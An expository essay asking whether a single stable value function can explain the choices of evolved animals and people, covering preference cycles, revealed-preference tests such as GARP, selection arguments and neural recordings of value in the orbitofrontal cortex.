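# Can a single stable value function explain the behaviour of evolved agents?

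## What a stable scalar value function claims

A scalar value function assigns one number to each option or state, such that an agent's behaviour maximises that number or its expected sum over time. Economists call the number utility. Biologists who study foraging often use the rate of energy gain as a stand-in for fitness. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical feedback, call the number reward at a single step and return when it is summed over time. Researchers in all three fields have used such functions to explain animal and human behaviour. Critics reply that no single fixed function could account for the behaviour of evolved organisms. Their simplest example is a loop in choice, in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

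Suppose a bird reliably takes a worm over a seed, a seed over a berry, and a berry over a worm, with the same foods and the same level of hunger each time. If a function v gives each food a fixed score and the bird always takes the food with the higher score, then v(worm) > v(seed), v(seed) > v(berry) and v(berry) > v(worm). Together, these inequalities imply that v(worm) > v(worm), which is impossible, so no three scores can match all three choices.

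A few terms recur throughout the dispute:

- A preference is a reliable tendency to take one option over another when both are on offer, as when the bird takes the worm and leaves the seed. (Some philosophers use the word for the mental state behind the tendency.)
- A menu is the set of options on offer at one choice: worm and seed on one visit, worm, seed and berry on the next.
- Transitivity means that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A bird that takes worms over seeds and seeds over berries should take worms over berries.
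- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the preference between two options does not depend on whether an inferior third is present. If the bird prefers the worm to the seed, an empty husk beside them should not turn it to the seed.
- Regularity means that adding an option never makes an option already there more likely to be chosen. A bird that takes the seed on 40% of visits should not take it on 60% once the husk appears.
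- An ordinal utility is a score in which only the order of the numbers matters. Worm 3, seed 2, berry 1 is the same ordinal utility as worm 100, seed 7, berry 0.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) treats principles of this kind as necessary conditions for a scale of value that holds across contexts. It also gives a stricter form of independence, the constant-ratio rule, under which adding a third option does not change the ratio of choices between the first two.

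A bird with stable values can still break the constant-ratio rule. Real animals choose with some noise, so suppose a random error is added to each food's value on each visit, and the bird takes the food with the highest total. A new option can then reduce visits to the worm but not increase them, because the worm has one more food to beat, so regularity holds. But suppose the bird splits its visits evenly between a worm and a seed, and someone adds a second worm that it can hardly tell from the first. The second worm takes nearly all its visits from the first, and the ratio of first worm to seed falls from 1:1 to about 1:2, although the value of each food is unchanged. A breach of regularity is therefore much better evidence against a stable value than a breach of the constant-ratio rule.

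### When a score exists

A strict preference over finitely many options has a score that respects it if and only if the preference contains no cycle. A cycle of any length rules out a score for the same reason as in the bird's case. If there is no cycle, at least one option beats no other. Otherwise one could keep moving from each option to a worse one and, with finitely many options, would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. We can give that option the score 1 and set it aside, then give 2 to an option that beats none of the rest, and continue until every option has a score. Whenever the animal prefers x to y, y must be set aside before x, so x gets the higher score.

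Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, prove a version that covers countably infinite sets and allows for indifference. Their condition also rules out loops that mix indifference with strict preference. For example, a bird might treat 10 seeds as equal to 11 and 11 as equal to 12, but choose 12 over 10. Its strict preferences form no cycle, but no score fits its choices if indifference must mean equal scores. Such a bird may just be bad at counting, so its choices are weak evidence against a stable value function.

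A score in this sense must respect every preference the animal has, but it may rank options the animal has never compared. Economists usually impose the stronger condition that one option scores higher than another if and only if the animal prefers it. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the requirement for such a score on a finite set, which is that the preference relation be complete (every pair compared) and transitive. For an animal that strictly prefers one member of every pair, the two kinds of score have equivalent requirements. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must either prefer A to C or prefer C to A, which would form a cycle. For purchases under a budget, economists use a related consistency test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

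### What the function takes as its input

So far the score has depended only on the food. Almost nobody who studies animals holds this strictest version of the claim. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. A score based only on the dish cannot fit all three choices, but nobody thinks she is inconsistent, because her appetite changed between them.

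Biologists therefore usually let the function take two inputs, the option and the chooser's internal state, so that v(lamb, hungry) and v(lamb, full) can be different numbers. The function still rules out a loop among choices that the animal makes in the same state. How much it rules out depends on whether the researcher specifies beforehand which variables count as state. If the researcher can explain a loop by any unmeasured shift in mood or digestion, no observed loop can count against the function.

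Redescribing the options has a similar effect. In another of Schuck-Paim and colleagues' examples, a guest takes a mango from a basket with many mangoes and one apple, but takes the apple when the two fruits are equally plentiful. Taking the only apple is rude, so "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options with different values. That redescription is sensible here, but if the description of every option includes all the available options, a value function can fit any pattern of choices.

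The most permissive version scores whole histories, meaning entire sequences of states and actions. Without further restriction it is empty. Give 1 to every history in which the bird does what it in fact does, and 0 to all others, and the looping bird becomes a perfect maximiser. (So does a pebble rolling downhill.)

Reinforcement learning avoids this by requiring the score of a history to be a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current step. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) summarises a theorem by Bowling and colleagues on when such a reward exists. Preferences over probability distributions of histories must satisfy five axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, were introduced above. Independence says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions,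 does not change which of the two is preferred. Continuity says, roughly, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be balanced by a suitable mix of chances. Temporal γ-indifference constrains how preferences respond to delay, and it supplies the discounting.

Each widening of the input makes the claim easier to satisfy but less informative, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between versions without saying so. A critic finds a loop, refutes the version that scores options alone, and concludes that organisms have no utility function at all. A defender explains the same loop by a change in hunger, then treats the strict version as if it had survived. The forum post *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* shows how easily this happens. It describes the idea it criticises as maximising a single fixed utility function over states, and suggests that humans and animals instead have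 values that context switches on and off. Whether these views conflict depends on what the state includes. If it lists only the food in the patch, hunger is context, but if it includes the bird's body, hunger is an ordinary input.

### What it would mean for the function to explain

A value function can explain choices in the weak sense of describing them compactly. Ten foods make 45 pairs, and a bird that always prefers one food in each pair could choose in 2^45 ways, about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these patterns fit a ranking. That is roughly one in ten million, so we learn a lot about an animal when ten fixed scores fit its choices. If scores can instead be assigned to histories without restriction, every pattern fits, so we learn nothing about the animal from a fit.

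A stable value function should predict new choices as well as describe past ones. For example, a researcher who has seen a bird take worms over seeds and seeds over berries can predict that it will take worms over berries. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* objects that if a choice is used to define the utility function, using the function to explain that choice is circular. This seems right, but the objection applies only to the choices used to define the function. Scores fitted to last week's choices can fail to predict this week's, so using them to predict new choices is not circular.

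The most ambitious claim is that the function represents a quantity the organism computes, for instance as the activity of some group of neurons. A function can describe and predict an organism's choices well even if the organism computes no such quantity. For example, a score that ranks worms above seeds and seeds above berries perfectly predicts the choices of a bird that follows the rule "worm if there is one, otherwise seed, otherwise berry", though the bird never computes a score. Similarly, an animal that chooses between food and safety may not have converted both into a common unit first.

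In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) disputes the claim that organisms compute a single value. He argues that natural selection has equipped them with many partly independent "vicarious selectors", mechanisms that screen out bad actions before those actions can kill, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. On his account, these selectors never merge into a one-dimensional utility. He also says that evolved value systems aim at maximising fitness. The two statements are compatible, since selection can favour whatever raises fitness without any organ tracking it. Even if his account is correct, a single score might still describe or predict an animal's choices.

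The word "rational" causes a similar problem. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) recounts three senses of the word that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished in 2006. Economic rationality means choosing consistently enough that an observer can treat the chooser as maximising expected utility. Biological rationality means maximising fitness. Psychological rationality, a sense Kacelnik attributes to philosophers as well as psychologists, means reasoning well and forming beliefs for appropriate reasons. If an animal's choices form a loop while its state stays constant, they directly violate economic rationality but are little evidence of how the animal reasons.

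Intransitive choices do not show that an animal is badly adapted. Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik and his colleagues, discusses their example of animals that occasionally try a poorer source of food to check whether the environment has changed. Their choices look intransitive, but the habit benefits them. Nor does consistency guarantee that an animal is well adapted, since a bird that always prefers poisonous berries to safe ones is consistent but will soon die.

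### The critics' argument

With these distinctions in place, the case against a single stable value runs as follows:

1. The value that a theorist attributes to an organism is inferred from the organism's behaviour.
2. If behaviour maximises a single value, it contains no preference cycles, and enough of any one good can make up for a lack of any other.
3. Organisms show preference cycles, and they have needs that nothing else can make up for.
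4. So no single stable value explains how organisms behave.

Premise 2's claim about cycles is a theorem for scores that depend only on the option, and it also holds for scores that depend on option and state, as long as the state does not change. But it need not hold for single choices when the animal maximises a long-run total. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a foraging model in which an animal that maximises its rate of food gain violates transitivity. Veit reports another model, in which the strategy that best avoids starvation and predators over a winter violates transitivity at intermediate energy reserves.

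A single value function requires that any two combinations of food and water be comparable, but it does not require that the two be exchangeable. Suppose an animal's value is the smaller of its food reserve and its water reserve, both measured in days. With ten days of food and two of water, the value is 2, and no amount of extra food can raise it or make up for lost water. Goods become exchangeable only under further assumptions, such as that value is the sum of the reserves, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

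A scalar score cannot represent every strict priority. Suppose an animal ranks situations by water first and considers food only to break ties. If both vary continuously, no score can represent this preference, even though it is complete and transitive. Gorno and Monteiro use this as their example of an obstacle other than a cycle. It is hard to know how much this matters for real animals, which presumably distinguish only finitely many levels of thirst. With finitely many levels of water and of food, a score that gives water a large enough weight produces the same ranking.

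Defenders of a single value function mostly dispute premise 3. They can cite *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017), which found that male flies ranked females transitively, or *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, which reports no violation of transitivity. Where violations occur, as in the worm's odour choices in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, they can try widening the function's input, which moves the dispute to premise 2.

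Theorists who think that value is made by comparison accept that cycles occur and that cycles rule out a fixed score. They object to premise 1's assumption that choices reveal a value each option had before the menu appeared. They think the chooser constructs the value at the moment of choice, from the options present. Veit recounts an exchange that illustrates the disagreement. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference to length, which would make no sense as a number if "longer than" could run in a circle. The economist Paul Anand answered with a comparison to sports teams. A low-ranked team may have just the right line-up to beat the champions, and nobody concludes that the results are incoherent.

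Those who argue for several separate objectives base their case on needs that nothing else can make up for, so they do not need cycles. The careful ones also see that premise 2 needs repair. Hamidi and Deacon grant that a fixed function can combine many drives into one scalar, and that a theorist can include shifting priorities in the state. They think the problem is the form of the needs, which act as limits to stay within and so can conflict with the independence axiom.

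Theorists who start from the regulation of internal needs dispute premise 1. A physiologist can measure blood sugar or body temperature without observing any choices, so a value based on how far such variables are from their set points does not have to be inferred from behaviour. These theorists disagree with each other about the conclusion. If a fixed formula combines all the distances into one number, the result is a scalar value function with internal state among its inputs. But Heylighen, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, thinks that keeping many connected variables within limits is a different kind of task from maximising a single quantity.

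## The case for one value behind behaviour

Defenders of a single value function argue from the consistency of choices, the problem of controlling one body, natural selection and recordings of neurons. The argument from consistency comes from economics and requires no assumptions about what happens inside the chooser.

### Consistent choices

Economists seldom see a shopper choose directly between two bundles of goods, so they infer her preferences from what she bought, the prices, and what else she could have afforded. If she buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other would have cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought, since she could have taken the other and spent the change on a little more of something. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any cycle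 of these revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

An agent with a budget of 8 can break the axiom in two purchases. On Monday apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and it buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges | 8 (bought) | 7 |
| 3 apples, 2 oranges | 7 | 8 (bought) |

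Each day the agent passed over a bundle that would have left it 1 to spare. Monday's purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle with more oranges, and Tuesday's reveals the opposite. (It buys more of whichever fruit is dearer.)

No agent that maximises a fixed utility function can do this if more fruit is always better, for the same reason that no fixed scores fit the looping bird. The surprising result is the converse, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as the equivalence of four conditions on a finite list of purchases:

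- Some preference relation explains the purchases and is locally non-satiated, which means that close to any bundle there is always a slightly better one.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There is a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for any two purchases s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

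Non-satiation matters because a function that gives every bundle the same number would otherwise fit any purchases at all.

In the inequality, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λ_t is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the agent then. For the fruit buyer, the inequality requires both u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − λ_Tue. Adding these gives λ_Mon + λ_Tue ≤ 0, which is impossible if both λs are positive.

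Suppose the agent had instead bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. Each bundle costs 8 on the day it was bought and would have cost 10 on the other day, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. The inequalities hold when both u's are 0 and both λ's are 1. Afriat's construction then gives the utility function min(a + 2o, 2a + o) − 8, where a is the number of apples and o the number of oranges.

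The main objection is that this function is only one of many that fit the same two purchases. The product a × o also fits them, since an agent maximising it would spend half its budget on each fruit. But Afriat's function ranks 8 apples and no oranges above one of each, and the product reverses that ranking. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that many utility functions may fit a finite dataset. So an agent that passes the test behaves as if it had some stable value function, but the test doesn't identify the function or show that the agent computes one.

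A defender of a single value function can accept that many functions fit the same purchases, because more purchases at more varied prices narrow the range. An agent can also fail the test of whether its choices fit any such function, so a pass is informative. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) report in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* that worms with 302 neurons pass this test when they choose between two kinds of bacteria.

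The defender would have more reason to worry if people were consistent in one part of life and inconsistent in another. Perfect consistency is rare, so economists measure how far someone falls short of it. One common score is the largest fraction of each budget at which the violations disappear. For the fruit buyer it is 7/8, because neither rejected bundle would count as affordable with less than 7 to spend. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed such scores for 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The same people also made 22 decisions in an experiment, each time splitting 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Their supermarket scores did not correlate with their scores in the experiment.

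If a general faculty for maximising value made people consistent, the two scores should have been correlated. Scores were moderately correlated when another 302 customers made risky, social and food choices within a single experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of several skills. The supermarket choices were also noisier and varied with the season and with discounts, which would weaken any correlation. The study compares how consistent people are, but doesn't test whether one function could fit a given person's choices in both settings. It is some evidence against a general faculty for maximising value, but little evidence against a stable value function within each domain.

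### One body, many needs

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives an anatomical reason to expect animals to be consistent, which GARP does not. An animal uses the same legs to walk to water, walk to food and run from a predator, and it can't do all three at once. The physiologist Charles Sherrington argued in 1906 that competing reflexes converge on a "final common path", where only one gains control of the muscles. David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea to whole behaviours in 1975. If feeding, drinking and fleeing all need the same body, something must determine which one the animal does.

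An animal's options often have little in common. A pool may offer water in safety, while a patch of berries offers calories, a chance to meet a mate and some risk from hawks. Comparing them by calories alone would work only if the animal always lacked calories most, but sometimes it lacks water or time more. Spurrett concludes that a measure for comparing all the options must be more abstract than any one good. An internal state that represented value on such a scale, and changed with the animal's needs and surroundings, would let the animal choose efficiently.

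Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover wrote in 1996 that the utility of competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension" for choice to be orderly. They drew this conclusion from rats that traded off electrical stimulation of the brain against sugar solution. The rats took account of what they gave up, even when one of the options combined both rewards. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is one good way to solve the problem.

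Some animals settle conflicts between behaviours without comparing them on a single scale of value. Certain sea slugs eat almost anything they find, and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone during egg-laying that suppresses feeding. Because egg-laying switches off feeding, the slug doesn't need to assign its eggs a low value. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that work similarly, with layers of control that override one another. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a fairly fixed ranking of drives is enough for most creatures, because signals from within the body are mostly reliable.

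Spurrett replies that a feeding animal still has to choose between foods, and that a nesting herring gull prefers to brood some eggs over others based on their size, shape and colour. Deciding when to stop feeding and start fleeing also involves weighing the benefit of more food against the risk of staying. Very hungry animals often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid, which they would not do if safety always ranked above food. An absolute ranking would also be wasteful, because a sparrow that always put water before food would abandon a full feeder for a single drop of water.

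This reply shows that animals benefit from weighing their needs against one another, but not that they weigh them all on one scale. Suppose hunger suppresses drinking, thirst suppresses fleeing and fear suppresses feeding, each through a separate nerve connection and with a strength that depends on the need. Whenever two of these behaviours compete, one wins, so the animal never freezes. But it feeds rather than drinks, drinks rather than flees and flees rather than feeds, which is a preference cycle. Having only one body forces the animal to choose between competing behaviours, but doesn't make those choices consistent with one another.

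A common scale might still take fewer resources to build. An animal with 20 incompatible behaviours has 190 pairs to settle, and 20 values on one scale would settle them all. How much this matters depends on how many of those conflicts arise and on the resources needed to keep the values up to date. Spurrett expects evolution to produce preferences only where their benefits outweigh the resources they require. He thinks real animals have a patchwork of incomplete comparisons, spread around the brain, with some urgent responses that bypass comparison. For example, an omnivore might have a finely graded ranking of foods but a much cruder way of switching between foraging and everything else. That is a good case for several local scales that approximate a single ideal scale.

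### What natural selection would favour

Natural selection can't equip an animal with a separate response to every situation it will meet, since many of those situations are new. The economist Arthur Robson started from this problem in a 2001 paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* An animal with a utility function can respond well to options its ancestors never faced. A bird that inherits only the rule "eat red berries" will do badly in a forest where the good berries are blue, but a bird that values sugar can learn to eat them.

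Selection favours animals that care about more immediate things, such as food, safety and their young, rather than fitness itself. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, explain why. Fitness plays out over more than a lifetime, so no animal could learn from its own results in time to use them. Gathering and processing the relevant information would also take a lot of effort.

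Price and Jones compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics. A shop owner who can't serve every customer herself pays her staff a commission, so that they pursue her goal by pursuing their own. In the analogy, selection is the owner (though it doesn't literally have goals) and the animal's motives are the staff.

The same paper shows that an animal can choose badly even with well-chosen values if it simply maximises their average. Herders in the dry north of Kenya keep camels as well as goats, although goat herds grow about three times as fast. A household that keeps only goats has a 0.4% chance of surviving in the long run, compared with nearly 70% for one with a mixed herd that is mostly camels. This is because growth multiplies from year to year. A lineage that doubles every year is four times as large after two years. If it triples in one year and stays level in the next,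 its average yearly factor is still 2, but it ends up only three times as large. A single year with a factor of zero wipes it out, however much it grows in other years. The same applies to an inherited strategy whenever a bad year hits all the animals that follow it.

Price and Jones conclude that selection should favour decision-makers who give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Their theory of choice keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity but drops independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Their result supports a single ranking of options but undermines the claim that organisms maximise the expected value of something. However, it depends on their assumption that the animal's values track only average survival and fertility. Logarithms of growth factors add up over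 time, so an animal that maximised the expected logarithm would choose correctly between the two lineages above and would also satisfy independence.

#### The cost of a cycle

Selection might also remove cyclic preferences because they waste energy. Suppose the bird that prefers worms to seeds, seeds to berries and berries to worms will spend one calorie to exchange a food for one it prefers. If it starts with a berry, it will swap the berry for a seed, the seed for a worm, and the worm for a berry. It will then have a berry again, having spent three calories, and be ready to repeat the same swaps. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

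A trader can exploit the fruit buyer in the same way. He can buy Monday's bundle for 7 at Tuesday's prices and sell it to the agent for 8 at Monday's, then do the same with Tuesday's bundle, buying at Monday's prices and selling at Tuesday's. In each round the agent spends 16 and the trader makes a profit of 2. The money pump index, which Chen and colleagues use as one of their measures of inconsistency, is this profit as a share of spending, here 12.5%.

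Selection provides a standard for judging these trades that doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. A bird that keeps losing calories will tend to leave fewer young, even if it prefers what it gets from each trade. Some people object that the agent has no reason to mind, because it prefers what it gets at every step, and that calling the whole sequence a loss privileges one of its preferences over the others. This objection has some force against the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational, but much less when the trades are judged by their effect on reproduction.

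A better objection is that wild birds don't meet traders. If the three swaps never come up in the right order, the bird loses nothing. Suppose a bird goes through the cycle once a month and loses three calories each time. Consistent preferences would save it about a tenth of a calorie a day, and if the extra neural machinery they required used more energy than that, selection would favour the inconsistent bird.

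But cyclic preferences can reduce the bird's fitness even without a trader making a particular sequence of offers. Suppose each of the three foods has a fixed effect on fitness, and no two are equally good. The foods then have an order from best to worst, so a bird with cyclic preferences must choose the worse food in at least one of the three pairs. It loses fitness whenever that pair comes up. The total loss is the difference between the two foods' effects on fitness multiplied by how often the bird has to choose between them. I find this argument much stronger than the money pump. It implies that cycles among nearly equal or rarely compared options may persist, while cycles among common options with very different effects on fitness should be rare.

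#### When fitness has no fixed ranking

That argument fails when an option's effect on fitness depends on what others are doing. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males hold large territories and can overpower blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings in the large territories that orange males can't fully watch. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively compared this to rock, paper, scissors, since each type can spread when the type it beats is common.

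Selection here always favours whichever type is fittest at the moment, but it doesn't increase average fitness. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a male averages 3 offspring against the type he beats, 2 against his own type and 1 against the type that beats him. In a population that is 80% orange, 10% blue and 10% yellow, an orange male averages 2 offspring, a blue one 1.3 and a yellow one 2.7. Yellow males therefore spread, but once they are common, blue males do best, and after them orange males again. The population average stays at 2 throughout.

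No individual lizard in this story has cyclic preferences, because males don't choose their throat colour. But an animal that could choose its colour would do best to be orange in a population of orange and blue males, blue among blue and yellow ones, and yellow among yellow and orange ones. These choices form a loop, and the animal would gain by them. A defender can restore a single function by making the mix of the population one of its inputs. This is reasonable, since the mix does affect how many offspring each type has, but it means that no ranking of the strategies themselves is stable.

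Many writers have treated fitness and utility as nearly the same quantity. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) finds it plausible, within limits, that the two often rank options in the same order, though people in a cultural species like ours may prefer what is popular even when it is bad for them. He rejects the separate claim that the two concepts play the same role in biology and economics.

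Part of Schulz's reason is that selection improves organisms by small steps, so it can get stuck at a trait that is better than similar ones but worse than some very different one. Economists' ideal agent, by contrast, picks the best of all available actions. Schulz also contrasts changing circumstances to fit wants with changing wants to fit circumstances. Prairie dogs dig tunnels that shelter them from extreme temperatures, and biologists see nothing odd in organisms changing their surroundings to suit their needs. Economists and philosophers are much more suspicious of a person who stops wanting whatever she can't have. She ends up satisfied, but she hasn't maximised the utility she started with.

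Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether biologists who describe evolved organisms as agents pursuing fitness are stating a fact or using a helpful fiction. In one of his examples, some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but the benefit is probably protection from predators. If they have an internal target, it is a level of light. Selection can thus produce an organism that reliably pursues one quantity other than fitness. None of these arguments rules out an organism that pursues several.

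### Value signals in the brain

If animals compute values, neuroscientists should be able to find them in the brain. Many have looked in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. For *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single cells there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, but chooses one drop of grape about as often as three of apple. A drop of grape is then worth about three drops of apple to the monkey, so the researcher can express any offer in common units.

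The experimenters then looked for cells whose firing varied with the values inferred in this way. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of cells: those whose firing varies with the value of one of the juices on offer, those that respond to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and those that respond to which juice it chooses. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) interprets the first group as the input to a decision and the other two as its output.

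In a follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported that this coding of value does not depend on which other options are available. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates this with a diner whose neurons respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. If the response to each option is fixed, and the animal takes whichever option produces the higher response, its choices can't form a cycle. However, the experiment found this invariance in some neurons, and it is a further claim that those neurons determine the choice.

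The signals also vary with internal state, much as the output of a value function that includes hunger would. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about the region, describes cells that respond to an odour associated with a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. In humans, some of the same areas respond to amounts of money, pleasant smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), though sceptical of a common currency, cites a study in which activity in one part of the region varied with the rate at which people would exchange money for attractive faces.

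Other findings fit a fixed scale less well. Spurrett points out that nervous systems usually encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline, and he cites evidence that they encode value this way too. Adding an option can therefore shrink the difference that the brain registers between the existing options. If all the values shrink together, their order stays the same, but the animal will confuse options of similar value more often. So an animal's choices can vary with the options available even when the order of its values is stable.

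#### From correlation to cause

A cell's firing may track value without contributing to the choice. It might reflect attention, for example, since animals attend more to what they want. To test for a causal role, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and two colleagues electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys in experiments published in 2020. Weak currents raised the apparent value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in predictable directions. Strong currents interfered with both the valuing and the comparing, and made the choices more erratic. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa then found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022). This is what one would expect if the brain first values the options and then compares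 them.

Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex have been harder to reconcile with this picture. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports this result in rats, and the same group had earlier found no effect from inactivating the outer part of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. In their account, the region represents the structure of a task, including what leads to what, and animals can use that structure to predict value, among other things.

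Differences between species and tasks may explain some of the conflict. Another possibility is that the brain computes values in several places. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that lesion and inactivation studies have given conflicting results, and lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. A rat that chooses normally without its orbitofrontal cortex might be using one of these. That would preserve the claim that rats compute values, but several signals would count as evidence for a single value only if someone showed that they agree with one another.

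Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain represents value as a common currency that it routinely uses for choice. They point out that economists define value through choices, which limits what neural recordings can establish about it. They also cite work on rules of thumb that people can follow without valuing anything. Their main alternative is that animals learn a policy, a rule that leads directly from situations to actions. A monkey could learn to reach for the grape juice when the amounts look a certain way, and strengthen or weaken that tendency after each result, without storing a value for grape juice. Cells that encoded the strength of this tendency would fire more for offers the monkey usually takes, so they could easily be mistaken for cells that encode value.

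Two findings are harder to explain with a policy. Some cells follow the value of one offer even when the monkey takes the other, and in 2020 researchers found that a weak current can shift choices as if one offer had become better. Neither finding rules out a policy, because a policy can use features of each offer, and stimulation can alter how strongly those features count. The value account is still disputed. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, describes the region as representing the reward value of tastes, touches and faces, while the value account is one theory among others in the review of theories from the same year.

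Suddenly changing an animal's needs is a better test than making more recordings from the same task. Suppose a monkey drinks its fill of grape juice and then, at its next choice, takes apple juice in proportions it has never chosen before. A monkey that values each juice afresh according to its thirst and appetite should make this change at once, while one following a policy learned only from past amounts would need new trials to adjust. But if the policy also takes fullness as an input, and the monkey has been full of grape juice before, the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

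## The case that no single value fits looping preferences

Some theorists think the brain creates value by comparing options, rather than valuing each option first and then comparing the values. Direct comparison easily produces cyclic preferences, even when the chooser follows one simple rule without error and its state never changes.

### Comparing one feature at a time

Suppose a bird scores three feeding patches on food, safety and nearness, with 3 as the best score:

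| Patch | Food | Safety | Nearness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

When choosing between two patches, the bird goes to the one that is better on more features. A beats B on food and nearness, B beats C on food and safety, and C beats A on safety and nearness. So the bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although every patch has the same total across the three features. Kenneth May described this majority rule in 1954.

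The totals don't have to be equal. If B scored 9 for safety, its total would be 12, twice that of either alternative. The bird would still leave it for A, which would be better on two of the three features.

Elections can produce the same pattern, which political theorists call the Condorcet paradox. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. The bird's three features act like three voters. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that a single person who judges by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. Such cycles need not be common. Each of the three features can rank three patches in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them (1 in 18) produce a cycle. An experimenter who tested the bird on a few sets of patches could easily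 conclude that it gave each patch a fixed value.

#### When feature-by-feature choice is consistent

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a more general rule in 1969, alongside evidence of cycles in people's choices. In his additive-difference model, the chooser takes the difference between two options on each feature, converts it into a strength of preference, and adds up the strengths. It prefers x to y if

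φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

Each function φ increases with the difference, and an advantage counts as much as a disadvantage of the same size, so φ(−d) = −φ(d). The majority rule is the extreme case in which every difference counts the same, regardless of size.

If each φ just multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the sum is the weighted total of x minus the weighted total of y, and that weighted total is a stable value function. Otherwise, preferences can loop. If the same φ applies to every feature of the bird's patches, the differences between A and B are 1, −2 and 1, so the bird prefers A to B if 2φ(1) > φ(2). The same condition makes it prefer B to C and C to A. Square roots satisfy this condition because they make large differences count for proportionally less, so the bird's preferences form a cycle. If φ takes squares, the cycle runs the other way. The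 cycle disappears only if φ(2) = 2φ(1).

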